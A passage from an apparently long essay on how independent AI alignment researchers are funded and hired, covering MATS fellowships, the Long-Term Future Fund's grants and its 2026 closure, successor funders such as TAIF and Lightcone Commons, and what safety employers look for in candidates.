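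The extension is closer to independent work. MATS expects fellows to pursue their research "with high autonomy" by then, and some work remotely. Fellows have no employer, and MATS tells them to treat the stipend for tax purposes as a private grant to an individual, partly for independent research. Extension fellows are independent in Wentworth's narrow sense, which requires only self-employment.

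Most extension fellows are not independent in his broader sense, because they are continuing a project they worked out with a mentor and needed the mentor's endorsement to stay. Turner was in nearly the opposite position in 2019, when he had a university post but was pursuing his own research idea. An extension fellow who wants to drop the project after two months for something the mentor thinks is misguided is in a weaker position than an LTFF grantee was. But the fellow is also much less likely to spend those months on a mistake that any experienced colleague would have caught.

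### After a rejection

Most fellowship applicants are rejected and have to decide what to do instead. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, describes the advice in rejection letters from more than 20 programmes, which an applicant with several rejections collected and compared using Claude. Almost all the letters encouraged people to apply again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot's introductory courses, which is frustrating advice for anyone who has already taken them. Many suggested doing work in public, such as posting research on a forum or code on GitHub. A few gave almost no feedback. MATS was among the more helpful programmes, and one person who reached its third stage received long feedback on their trial task, much of it written by a language model.

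The same writer ranked the programmes by difficulty, with MATS, Astra and the company fellowships at the top. Below them are mentored programmes such as Pivotal and SPAR, which offers part-time projects. Introductory courses come next, and at the bottom are activities anyone can start without permission, including hackathons, reading groups, self-study and writing in public. A commenter objected that part-time unpaid programmes did not belong on the same level as full-time paid ones, but nobody disputed the bottom level.

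Byrnes and Wentworth entered the field in much this way, and funders then paid them to continue on their own. People who do the same now are usually preparing for their next application. Their work may be just as good, and with an agent and a small open-weight model it can be much more ambitious than a forum post from 2019. But streams favor applicants whose work fits an existing agenda, so newcomers have a reason to choose practice projects that fit one.

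According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 per cent of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. Returning applicants did better overall, mostly because they were more likely to get through the early stages. The difference was much smaller among people who reached the final stage. The analyst could not tell whether returning applicants had improved since they last applied or whether those who had nearly got in were more likely to reapply.

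Others continue alignment research without a programme. MATS made no offer to nearly 2,100 applicants in summer 2026. If one in 17 of them worked alone on alignment that summer, there were as many of these solo researchers as fellows in the cohort.

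## What funders pay for, and how their terms changed

From 2017 to 2026, the LTFF was the best-known source of income for researchers who continued without a fellowship. It made more than 820 grants, totalling just under $35 million according to EA Funds, the grantmaking organisation that ran it. The average grant was about $42,000, which a MATS extension fellow now receives in stipends in five and a half months. Some of the money went to charities, companies and events, but most of the listed grantees are individuals who asked for a few months' pay.

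### How a fund decides on one person

An applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund sent in a plan and a budget, and one manager took charge of the application. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, set out who qualified because their lawyers had asked them to. Applicants could be starting a career, considering a change of career or already several years into one, so career stage ruled out almost no one. They had to show they had the skills for the work, through experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". The criteria did not require an employer or a university affiliation.

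The manager then judged whether the work was worth paying for. A staff member at the fund guessed, in the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), that managers wrote out a cost-benefit estimate for 5 to 20 per cent of grants. A manager who had already made an estimate for independent researchers in general did not need to repeat it for each one.

References mattered most when the fund manager could not follow the research. In 2023 the fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, while MIRI paid the other half. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had read little of her central work and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on good references and on some of her comments in other discussions, which seemed to him to show a deep understanding of alignment. Managers also sometimes rejected a project that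 had looked good at first because of something surprising they had learned in confidence, so an applicant could be turned down without any fault in their public record.

When the fund's managers disagreed, they voted. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $99,330 grant to a group that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The grant was approved because one manager strongly supported it, although the two others who examined it closely doubted that it met the fund's standard. The fund tended to approve a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, on the theory that projects everybody mildly likes rarely turn out to be very important. This suited people with unusual research ideas, who needed to convince only one manager.

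The manager then set the amount. A common rule, especially for unproven people, was to offer about 70 per cent of what the person would earn for similar industry work in the same place, so someone who could earn $150,000 would get about $105,000. If the request was far from that figure, the manager adjusted it, more often down than up, and the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the result. Habryka wanted pay high enough to keep talented people from leaving for industry, but he also wanted to put off people who applied because they expected little supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress. He thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, because they pay for their own insurance and administration.

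A charity can spend its money only on charitable purposes, so before it pays an individual it must confirm that the work qualifies and that the payment is legal. Some grants went through a fiscal sponsor, an existing organisation that receives and administers money for a person or project. A company called Ashgro did this for Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment.

The LTFF seems to have paid grantees in advance, since one asked in 2025 whether leftover money had to be returned at the end of a grant. Grantees worked until the money ran out and then applied again, and each renewal gave the fund's managers new evidence about the person. Logan Smith, who works on interpretability, received $40,000 every six months for two years. Turner received a $30,000 grant in 2020, another in 2021 and a $31,500 supplement in 2022. In April 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a full year.

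### What the LTFF paid for as it grew

The Long-Term Future Fund awarded $488,350 to 13 grantees in the round covered by its *April 2020* (2020) announcement. Tushant Jha got $40,000 to work on strategy and alignment while retraining for a career in them. Another grantee received $7,700, so the $10,000 minimum that Habryka had defended a year earlier no longer held. By the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, managers expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year, compared with $1.4 million in 2020. They also passed some applications to private donors. The fund's *December 2021* (2021) report lists $50,000 for Wentworth's research among that round's most exciting public grants, although a private funder was to pay it.

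Applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund paid out 327 grants and accepted 37.4 per cent of applicants. Half of the applicants who were not rejected in the first quick review received funding, and the median applicant heard back in 29 days.

| Period | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 round | 13 | $488,350 | $38,000 |
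| November 2020 to spring 2021 | 27 | $1.65 million | $61,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $38,000 |

Grants in that third period funded many kinds of solo work. Joseph Bloom got $50,000 for six months of interpretability experiments, and Tamsin Leake got $30,000 for six months on agent foundations. Upskilling grants ranged from $3,600 for one anonymous person's studies to $96,000 for Chu Chen to spend a year learning to do technical alignment research. Another person received $65,000 to spend six months working through a published curriculum and doing a project. Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research, during which he also planned to start a group in Buenos Aires, while Rusheb Shah received $50,000 for six months. The rule about local industry pay and the amounts applicants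 requested probably each explain part of the gap.

Caleb Parikh, then director of EA Funds, defended the size of these grants. He argued that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI lab, and that a grant came without health insurance, an office or much security.

The LTFF also funded the fellowships that would later compete with it. In June 2022 it gave SERI $316,000 for MATS, and over the following year it paid several people to continue the work they had begun there. David Udell got $100,000 for a year, Jeremy Gillen $40,000 for six months, Matt MacDermott $24,000 for three months, and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi $32,000 for a four-month extension in London. A team of four got $167,480 for six months. These five grants alone total $363,480, more than the LTFF's June 2022 grant for MATS. The LTFF also paid stipends for the MATS extension, which the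 programme now funds itself.

In 2023 the managers wrote more favourably about independent research than they had in 2019. Habryka still disagreed with the direction of Turner's work, but he now counted the grants to Turner "among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years", because Turner kept finding more than expected in an approach Habryka had thought fruitless. Habryka argued that it is more important to reward researchers whose results show the funder to be partly wrong than those whose results the funder could have predicted.

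### The shortage of 2023

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which ended a major source of money for work on long-term risks. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of that year. By its managers' scoring, the new standard would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. In July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve and had recently been spending about that much every month. The managers put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of the grants that met the new standard.

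Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. While the fund tried to become less dependent on it, Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for each dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, and donors used up the whole match. The fund's standard for making grants peaked around September 2023 and had fallen back to roughly its early 2023 level by spring 2024.

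Over the 11 months from May 2023, the fund accepted 19.3 per cent of applicants, about half the earlier rate, and made 13 grants a month, down from 20. The average grant hardly changed. Habryka had wondered whether to cut stipends so that the field could better survive such shocks, even if that meant losing some talented people. Judging by its totals, the fund mostly paid fewer people instead. For someone living from grant to grant, a grant "on hold" was little better than a refusal, because they still had to pay rent.

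During the shortage the managers also became stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability. They explained that other funders and employers now supported it, partly thanks to the LTFF's own grantees. Logan Smith, Hoagy Cunningham and their collaborators had used sparse coding to find readable concepts inside language models at about the same time as Anthropic. Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the fund's 2024 report, believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid for this kind of work. He considered the independent work and Anthropic's, taken together, to be among the most meaningful advances of 2023.

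A senior figure in technical AI safety who read a draft strongly disagreed, and thought Anthropic's research was far more valuable because it gave others enough evidence to build on, whereas the independent version settled little. Zhang found this plausible but said he lacked the expertise to judge. If the critic was right, the independent team's weakness was how much it could prove, and a lab's greater compute and staff should help with that.

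### A round that still named independent researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had been taking applications all year round. For early 2025 it went back to fixed rounds, with a deadline of 15 February, answers by 31 March and most payments by the end of April. In its announcement, the fund listed "independent researchers and writers" and promising people trying to move into work on existential risk among those it frequently funded, and it invited individuals anywhere in the world to apply.

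The managers said they had many more good opportunities to fund than a year earlier, but less money, with more conditions attached. They hoped that a funding round would let them compare applicants and reset their standard. Urgent applicants could use a faster route, but with lower odds of being funded.

According to the application form, the fund also could not make grants that ended after 31 August 2025, so anybody who applied in February could not get a year's support. Several people asked why, and the managers lifted the limit around the deadline without explaining the reason for it in the discussion. A team with several funders could work around such a rule more easily than somebody whose only income was the grant.

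### Why the LTFF closed

EA Funds announced the closure on 11 August 2026. Its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the reasons. In it, Parikh, who led the fund by then, spoke for himself and warned that other managers might disagree with parts of what he wrote.

One reason was that the LTFF was no longer one of the few grantmakers in AI safety, as it had been when it started in 2017. Others had since set up high-volume programmes in technical safety, policy, field-building and career transitions. Supporting career transitions had been one of the main purposes of the LTFF's grants to individuals.

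Parikh also doubted that he and his colleagues should spend their time this way. Processing small grants well takes dedicated staff, but he thought full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they are judging and struggle to become confident in overlooked ideas. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who did research or ran organisations and made grants on the side. Those people now had other work that seemed more valuable, and Habryka had just started a funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

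The third reason was legal. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, could handle most of its grants easily. But many of the grants Parikh was most excited about were unusual, such as those to individuals, to companies, or for work close to political advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and carried more risk for the charity. He had been "shaping what I was willing to consider" around what it could easily process. He considered this a reasonable tradeoff for the charity, but did not want to make it himself.

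The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, much of it to go through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start a successor. They retired the name because the fund's record reflected particular people's judgement, and a new team should earn its own. One reader welcomed the plan but pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients would still be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding on grants. Commenters had made the same complaint in 2019.

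### What replaced it

The successor is the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists individuals first among those it supports. Grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, and applications are always open. The six-month study of a small open-weight model budgeted earlier, at $47,520, falls within the typical range, but the study of a trillion-parameter model, at about $256,000, would be an unusually large request.

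In the launch post, EA Funds argued that the field has "a lot of machinery for finding and developing people", including upskilling grants, fellowships and courses, but much less for starting organisations. Lundin's team expects far more money to arrive soon. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving, at which point there would be a shortage of good places to send it. Organisations can absorb large sums, but they need founders. The number of people who try to found one depends partly on how long they have to go without pay, so a quick first cheque of $25,000 might create an organisation that would otherwise not exist.

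Much of this argument also applies to a solo researcher, who has to choose between months of uncertain fundraising and a safe job. EA Funds warns that people who cannot get money in time may settle for a doctorate or a secure post. The difference is what the funder hopes will happen afterwards. A first $25,000 for one person with an idea looks the same whether that person wants to hire a team or work alone for the next ten years. But a fund that expects most of its grants to return little, and relies on a few very large successes, has reason to prefer the person who wants to hire.

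TAIF began with a seed grant of about $1 million, enough for about 21 of the small-model studies if it spent nothing on anything else. The LTFF was spending that much every month in spring 2023. Lundin's team is trying to raise more. It promised a first quarterly report, with figures on response times, before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge it on those reports. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, lists TAIF on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page but does not recommend it, because the charity had not yet evaluated it.

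Lightcone Commons is a marketplace where several funders share one pool of applications. It is run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Paid evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving away that round. If one is giving $10 million and the other $5 million, the first pays $40,000 of a $60,000 project and the second pays $20,000. The method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightspeed Grants, a forerunner in 2023, tried to stop donors from each waiting to see whether somebody else would pay first.

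Lightcone Commons planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, from funders including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Even the lower figure is more than the LTFF paid out in the 16 months to April 2023. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* by thezvi (2026), one of the evaluators, any individual could apply by 23 August, recommendations were due by about 23 October, and a second round was to finish in January 2027. The organisers had also copied in most of the LTFF's applications, with the applicants' permission. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them.

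The form has four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submitting. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page, the platform will determine whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, act as their fiscal sponsor. If it does not, some funders on the platform can still pay, because their money is not restricted to charity. The organisers warn that they can rarely send money to Russia or India. The platform partly solves the legal problem Parikh described, because one team does the checks for every funder.

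However, the fees could discourage small grants. Evaluators get 2 per cent of the money that funders entrust to them, and the platform takes another 3 per cent. On a $40,000 grant, the fees total $2,000, which is what Habryka estimated in 2019 it cost to administer a grant of any size. Better software may have lowered that cost. But an evaluator with $1 million to recommend earns $20,000 whether they choose two organisations or investigate 25 strangers, even though investigating the strangers takes much longer. Evaluators may choose small grants anyway, since Habryka's platform advertises that many of the most effective grants are small.

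Both successors depend on donors whose wealth comes partly from AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading labs were to lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspected that other large funders, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, were also heavily exposed to such a fall. One person he consulted thought the chance "not that low", and another pointed out that research money might matter less if that happened.

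### Where else somebody without an employer can apply

Coefficient Giving is the largest of the established funders. Eli Rose and Asya Bergal, a former LTFF chair, wrote its 2024 call for projects that build up the field, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. Grants range from small sums for individuals to several years' support for organisations. Applications are open continuously, and most decisions take up to eight weeks. The call covers projects such as courses, events, reading groups and podcasts, and past recipients include MATS and BlueDot. It is not mainly meant for research, although a project may contain some, so a person could get money to run a reading group more easily than to spend a year working on corrigibility.

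Coefficient Giving has separately paid individuals for study and career changes. In early 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it ran a call for technical safety research with about $40 million to spend. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* page still lists technical research first among the work it supports, but the most prominent invitation there is to founders, through a scheme called Project Tailwind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the scheme offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The larger amount is more than half of what the LTFF gave away in its whole existence. In the same post, the blog's author listed new openings for founders, mathematicians and AI company staff, then asked what everybody else should do and said he was "still working on figuring out a good answer".

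The Alignment Project, one of two schemes run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has £27 million from governments, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications to the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, and may also get computing and expert advice. "Independent" in that headline means outside the AI companies. AISI reported that its applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so it evidently treats an affiliation as normal, though these figures don't show how it treats people without one.

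AISI's other scheme, the Challenge Fund, has two application stages and detailed guidance on eligible costs. Until mid-2025 it paid only when a project was complete. AISI then switched to monthly payments in arrears, mainly to help smaller organisations with cash flow. Someone living on savings would still have to work for a month before receiving any money, and would need to produce the kind of budget a university research office normally prepares.

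Regranting is much looser. A donor gives an expert a budget, and the expert chooses whom to support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* page records $5.1 million in 331 grants by 22 experts, an average of about $15,000. People have an advantage if they know one of the experts or if one of them reads their writing, but anyone can appeal to the site's donors directly, as Demski did.

Two smaller schemes have their own conditions. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* publicised a $1 million funding round by the platform grantmaking.ai, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects that reduce existential risk from AI. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme offers money, computing and office space, but prioritises people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

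The AI developer Thinking Machines offers outside researchers credit on Tinker, its service for training models. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites anyone with a suitable safety project on open-weight models to apply for up to $50,000 in credit. That would more than cover the computing for the small-model study, but it would not cover a researcher's living expenses.

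| Scheme | Can an unaffiliated person apply? | For what | Host institution required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIF | Yes | New projects and training, typically $10,000 to $150,000 | No |
| Lightcone Commons | Yes, though rarely from Russia or India | Any project the funders value | No; it can act as fiscal sponsor |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity building | Yes | Courses, events, groups, media; research only as a side product | No |
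| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | Yes, as a founder | Starting an organisation, up to $20 million or more | No, but the aim is to create one |
| AISI, Alignment Project | Unclear | Research projects, £50,000 to £1 million | Unclear; most applicants have one |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | Unclear | Research on AISI's priorities, paid in arrears | Unclear |
| Manifund | Yes | Whatever a regrantor or donor will back | No |
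| Thinking Machines | Open to anyone with a suitable project | Up to $50,000 in training credit | None stated |

Several larger funds are barely an option for individual researchers. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), an announcement about matching organisations with donors, put that year's round at $34.92 million, about as much as the LTFF gave in nine years. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists universities and specialist firms among the recipients of a fund that AI companies helped to set up.

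### Did funders lose faith in people working alone?

Without a count of individual grants across all these funders, the size of any decline is a guess. The LTFF certainly paid fewer people after early 2023 and has now closed, but several of the schemes in the table did not exist in 2019. If individual grants did decline, funders may have come to doubt that people do good research alone, moved their money to other channels for the same kind of person, or turned to organisations because of the paperwork. Only the first reason would count against a strong newcomer who applies alone to a funder still willing to support individuals.

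The funders' public statements give little evidence that they came to doubt independent research. Habryka became more enthusiastic about Turner over the years, the LTFF still advertised for independent researchers in 2025, and Parikh did not mention poor results among his reasons for closing. Parikh also wanted to preserve a place where individuals could apply "without needing an introduction". Habryka came closest to expressing doubt when he worried about applicants who want a grant because nobody will supervise them, and he responded by limiting pay. These statements are imperfect evidence, because a funder who had stopped believing in solo research would have little reason to announce it, and rejected applicants rarely publish the reasons they were given.

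EA Funds seems to have become less interested in paying people to study. Its new team lists upskilling grants among the things the field already has, although it still accepts applications for training. The list reflects what the team thinks is scarce, not whether recipients used their grants well.

The explanation with the clearest support is that money moved to other programmes. Parikh gave other funders' programmes as a reason for leaving, and the LTFF had already become stricter on interpretability because others were paying for it. This explanation is incomplete, because in 2023 the money had disappeared rather than moved. The new programmes also don't fund quite the same thing. A fellowship pays somebody like Gillen or MacDermott to keep working after the first 12 weeks, as the LTFF once did, but it also requires a mentor's endorsement, and Project Tailwind requires a founder.

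Parikh's account also supports the paperwork explanation, since he admitted that legal difficulty had changed which grants he would consider. EA Funds says that larger funders find it impractical to evaluate small grants or to reply within weeks. But most of the LTFF's grants caused no trouble, EA Funds is trying to streamline the others, and Lightcone Commons was built to handle the checks for funders.

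Less paperwork probably also helped to shift funding from individual researchers to programmes like MATS. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026. A foundation can support all of those researchers through one agreement with MATS. To support them separately, it would have to read 126 plans, call the referees, settle 126 stipends and get its lawyers' approval for each grant.

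## What solo work proves to an employer

Many people who work alone on a grant hope it will lead to a job. At the end of its spring 2024 extension, MATS asked 16 fellows what they wanted to do next, and almost all named working at an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. An independent researcher who wants such a job has to convince an employer who has never seen them work.

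In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda wrote that hiring managers look for evidence that is hard to fake, because they are betting on very little information and every applicant is trying to look like the perfect choice. How much a solo record helps depends on what the manager needs to know. MATS has twice interviewed people in the field about this.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

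In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held anonymous interviews with 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for 30 minutes to two hours each. That May, it published its conclusions in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which divides researchers into three types.

Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an existing agenda, and use each result to choose the next experiment. MATS gave Ethan Perez as its main example. Connectors link theory to experiments and come up with new agendas. MATS named Christiano, Hubinger and Turner as examples. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are at their best managing people and projects. MATS warned that few people fit one type exactly, and that experienced researchers are often impossible to classify.

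| Where the person would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had long backlogs of experiments and wanted people who could work through them. A small organisation usually forms around one Connector's idea, and the founder rarely wants a second person with a different idea. As organisations approached 20 staff, they ran short of managers. Academics also wanted Iterators most, though they rated Connectors more highly than the companies or the small organisations did.

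The last row of the table is based on what funders told MATS. They thought there were plenty of talented applicants for independent research, but they wanted more proposals on a few established directions and fewer "speculative new agendas". MATS inferred that they would rather fund Iterators. The funders' public statements gave little sign that they had come to doubt independent research. In private, some of them still wanted to pay people to work alone, but preferably on other people's ideas, whereas Wentworth had written his 2021 guide for people who would find their own.

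When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, the interviewee replied that many such people "don't actually have very good ideas". Few organisations wanted to hire Connectors, although most would have made an exception for an experienced one with a strong record. MATS concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors. It also saw few openings for theorists whose work had no connection to current AI systems.

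One reader of the study objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. One of the study's writers replied that MATS had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. Another reader thought vacancies were a poor guide to where a person would do most good, since the hundredth researcher on a topic adds less than the first. The writer answered that interviewees often asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, so useful experiments were nowhere near running out. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said managers were the team's most important vacancy. The ranking is therefore best read as a list of the jobs existing teams wanted to fill in early 2024.

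### Too few people to supervise

John Teichman of MATS did 23 more interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organisations based on its own knowledge of the field and included some that work on policy. Teichman called the result a synthesis of impressions and did not count how many people held each view, so the two sets of interviews can't be compared numerically.

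His main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. An organisation may have money for ten more people, but each senior researcher can guide only a few well. Organisations therefore tried to hire people who could set their own direction and contribute immediately. Some larger ones instead had senior staff free to supervise but were constrained by internal limits on headcount.

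A bad hire uses up supervision that an organisation cannot spare. Employers therefore relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they knew. Teichman reported that these gave them much better evidence than qualifications, interviews or even publications.

AI agents seemed to be making the shortage worse. Interviewees said that senior engineers notice when an agent has designed a program badly, while junior engineers often accept code that somebody has to rewrite later. Interviewees also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

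Job advertisements show the same preference for experience. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, an unsigned analysis of public vacancies at eight AI safety organisations, classes 6 per cent of them as open to people early in their careers. These vacancies had a word such as "intern" or "junior" in the title, or asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46 per cent had a senior title. Most of the rest gave no indication, so some may have been open to beginners. The analyst suspected that beginners' prospects were worse than these figures suggest, because organisations fill many jobs through personal contacts without advertising them.

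### What a solo record can show

Employers do not require research to come from an institution. Nanda called public research output an applicant's best credential, and thought good work counted the same whether its author was at a prestigious university or was "a random independent researcher". On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells applicants who have done interesting independent research to put it at the top of their résumé. About half of its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience.

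*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that leaders of safety organisations strongly urged applicants to publish projects, posts and even comments, because these show that a person can do the work and is energetic and reasonable. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the ideal candidate as someone who can take responsibility for a piece of work without help, and treats "a few impressive projects" as proof in place of years of experience. BlueDot also recommends its own course as a strong signal of motivation, so it has an interest in telling readers that a lack of experience is easy to make up for.

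A solo researcher with good published work has shown that they can choose a question, keep going without a deadline and finish. MATS's application records offer some support for treating such work as useful evidence. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis, found that reviewers' scores for applicants' earlier publications were the best single predictor of whether fellows in two recent cohorts went on to publish. In the same cohorts, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that a score for research independence seemed to help predict how highly mentors later rated a fellow. The samples were small, and both analyses cover only people MATS had admitted, so they cannot show how useful a solo record is for judging anyone else.

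Solo researchers most obviously lack a referee whom the employer trusts. Nanda wrote that American referees routinely exaggerate, which makes their letters nearly useless unless the employer knows the referee. One of Teichman's interviewees similarly complained that professors all say their students are brilliant. A warm letter from a former manager at a software company will therefore do little for a solo researcher. A famous co-author's name isn't enough either, since Nanda was sure that at least one paper he had co-authored in the past year or two was substantially false.

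The summer 2026 applications to MATS give a rough idea of how much a referee in the field matters. According to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of those who did not. Part of this gap reflects experience, because people with such referees have usually worked in the field already. The analyst also found that references added only modestly to what the rest of the application showed. About 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked had no referee of this kind, so a newcomer without one still had a chance of reaching a mentor's list.

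A solo researcher also has little chance to practise on a very large shared codebase. Nanda's reading list and exercises prepare people for independent research, and he thought that preparation was often enough for a university lab. But he warned that most companies set a much higher engineering standard, because hundreds of researchers work on the same code. Teichman found that the leading companies separate research on new safety methods from building those methods into a product. They fill most of the product jobs from their own engineers, and nobody can learn that work outside the companies. The research jobs are more open to outsiders with a particular skill, such as designing evaluations.

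Solo work doesn't show whether someone works well with others, which several employers cared about. Managers at growing organisations told MATS in 2024 that people with strong research vision often seemed worse at compromise. They chose candidates with good interpersonal skills and left the vision to the existing leaders. About 18 months later Ryan Kidd, who had managed the 2024 study, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were still the field's easiest opportunity. A year of solitary research is poor preparation for that sort of job and even weaker evidence that someone could do it.

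AI agents have probably also made public work weaker evidence of skill. In 2019 an employer could assume that someone who published working experiments had written the code and understood it. Now an agent may have run the experiments and written them up. Live interviews partly address this, and Anthropic's include coding in a shared online editor. Solo researchers can also record why they chose a question and which results made them change direction, so that an interviewer can test whether they understand those decisions.

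Independent researchers can also find a referee without a fellowship, although it takes longer. Nanda advised people to find collaborators, and to approach possible mentors through an introduction or a good cold email, with some research of their own to show. If a researcher extends a team's published experiment and then works through the results with a member of the team, that member can see directly how the researcher thinks.

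### Proven researchers and beginners

The shortage of supervisors should help an independent researcher who has already produced good work. If a senior researcher has time to guide four people, a beginner takes one of those places, while somebody who can run a project unaided takes none and may be able to supervise others within a year or two. A manager therefore has a good reason to prefer the person who can work unaided, even if the beginner is cleverer.

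An experienced independent researcher may have an advantage over a recent fellow. Teichman's interviewees said that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to show whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Two years of good research without a supervisor shows that a researcher can work independently. Turner, for example, went from LTFF grants to Google DeepMind, though one case doesn't show how many people build such a record.

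The same shortage works against beginners. They have no record to show, and an employer would have to spend time teaching them. If they try to build a record alone, they lack the supervision that would help them improve. rmoehn was in this position in Kagoshima. Several leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought one to three years of relevant experience and a short course were enough for many safety jobs, but not for technical research.

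Employers in 2025 wanted much the same evidence as Habryka wanted in 2019, but applicants faced more competition. By January 2026 MATS alone had trained 446 fellows, most of whom had a mentor who could give employers an opinion of them. A beginner with one decent solo project now looks weaker than one did in 2019, even if the project is better.

Teichman also reported that a majority of the technical organisations he interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. This could help people with their own agendas. Wentworth's broader kind of independence is close to MATS's description of a Connector, so if the forecast is right, employers will come to value a kind of independence that most of them did not want in 2024.

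MATS's interviewees in 2024 disagreed about which skills the field would need later. When a reader asked how well the study had held up, Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that companies still wanted Iterators, but were starting to look for ones with exceptional research taste, or for people who were part Iterator and part Connector. The reader worried that Connectors might become more valuable in theory without jobs for them ever appearing. A small organisation built around its founder's idea would still have little reason to hire someone with competing ideas. The new demand could come as money for founders, which would suit people who want to run an organisation better than people who want to work alone.

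Connectors are also hard to develop in isolation. MATS's interviewees thought that Connectors learn mainly by arguing with many other people in the field, and that the most reliable way to recognise a good one is for several experts to talk with them over weeks. A solo Iterator can at least point to experiments that others can rerun.

Both studies are also weakened because MATS, which trains researchers and helps them find jobs, wrote up the employers' views without naming the employers. Teichman concluded that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring and recommended that fellows leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor. These conclusions are plausible, and Nanda and the 2019 grantmakers said similar things about references. But MATS benefits if employers and applicants believe the conclusions, and outsiders cannot check the interviews.

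### What MATS alumni went on to do

The best evidence on how many trained researchers end up working alone is a survey that MATS ran in early to mid 2024 of people from its first four programmes, held between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning in alignment, 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on making AI more capable.

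The 29 per cent is about 21 people, so independent research was a common next step for people who had already been mentored. Some may have chosen it and others may have had no better offer, but the published results do not separate the two groups. One respondent planned to work through about ten project ideas alone. Another had applied for years for safety jobs that fitted their circumstances, and now found short grants too stressful. A third called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they met through MATS made a great difference.

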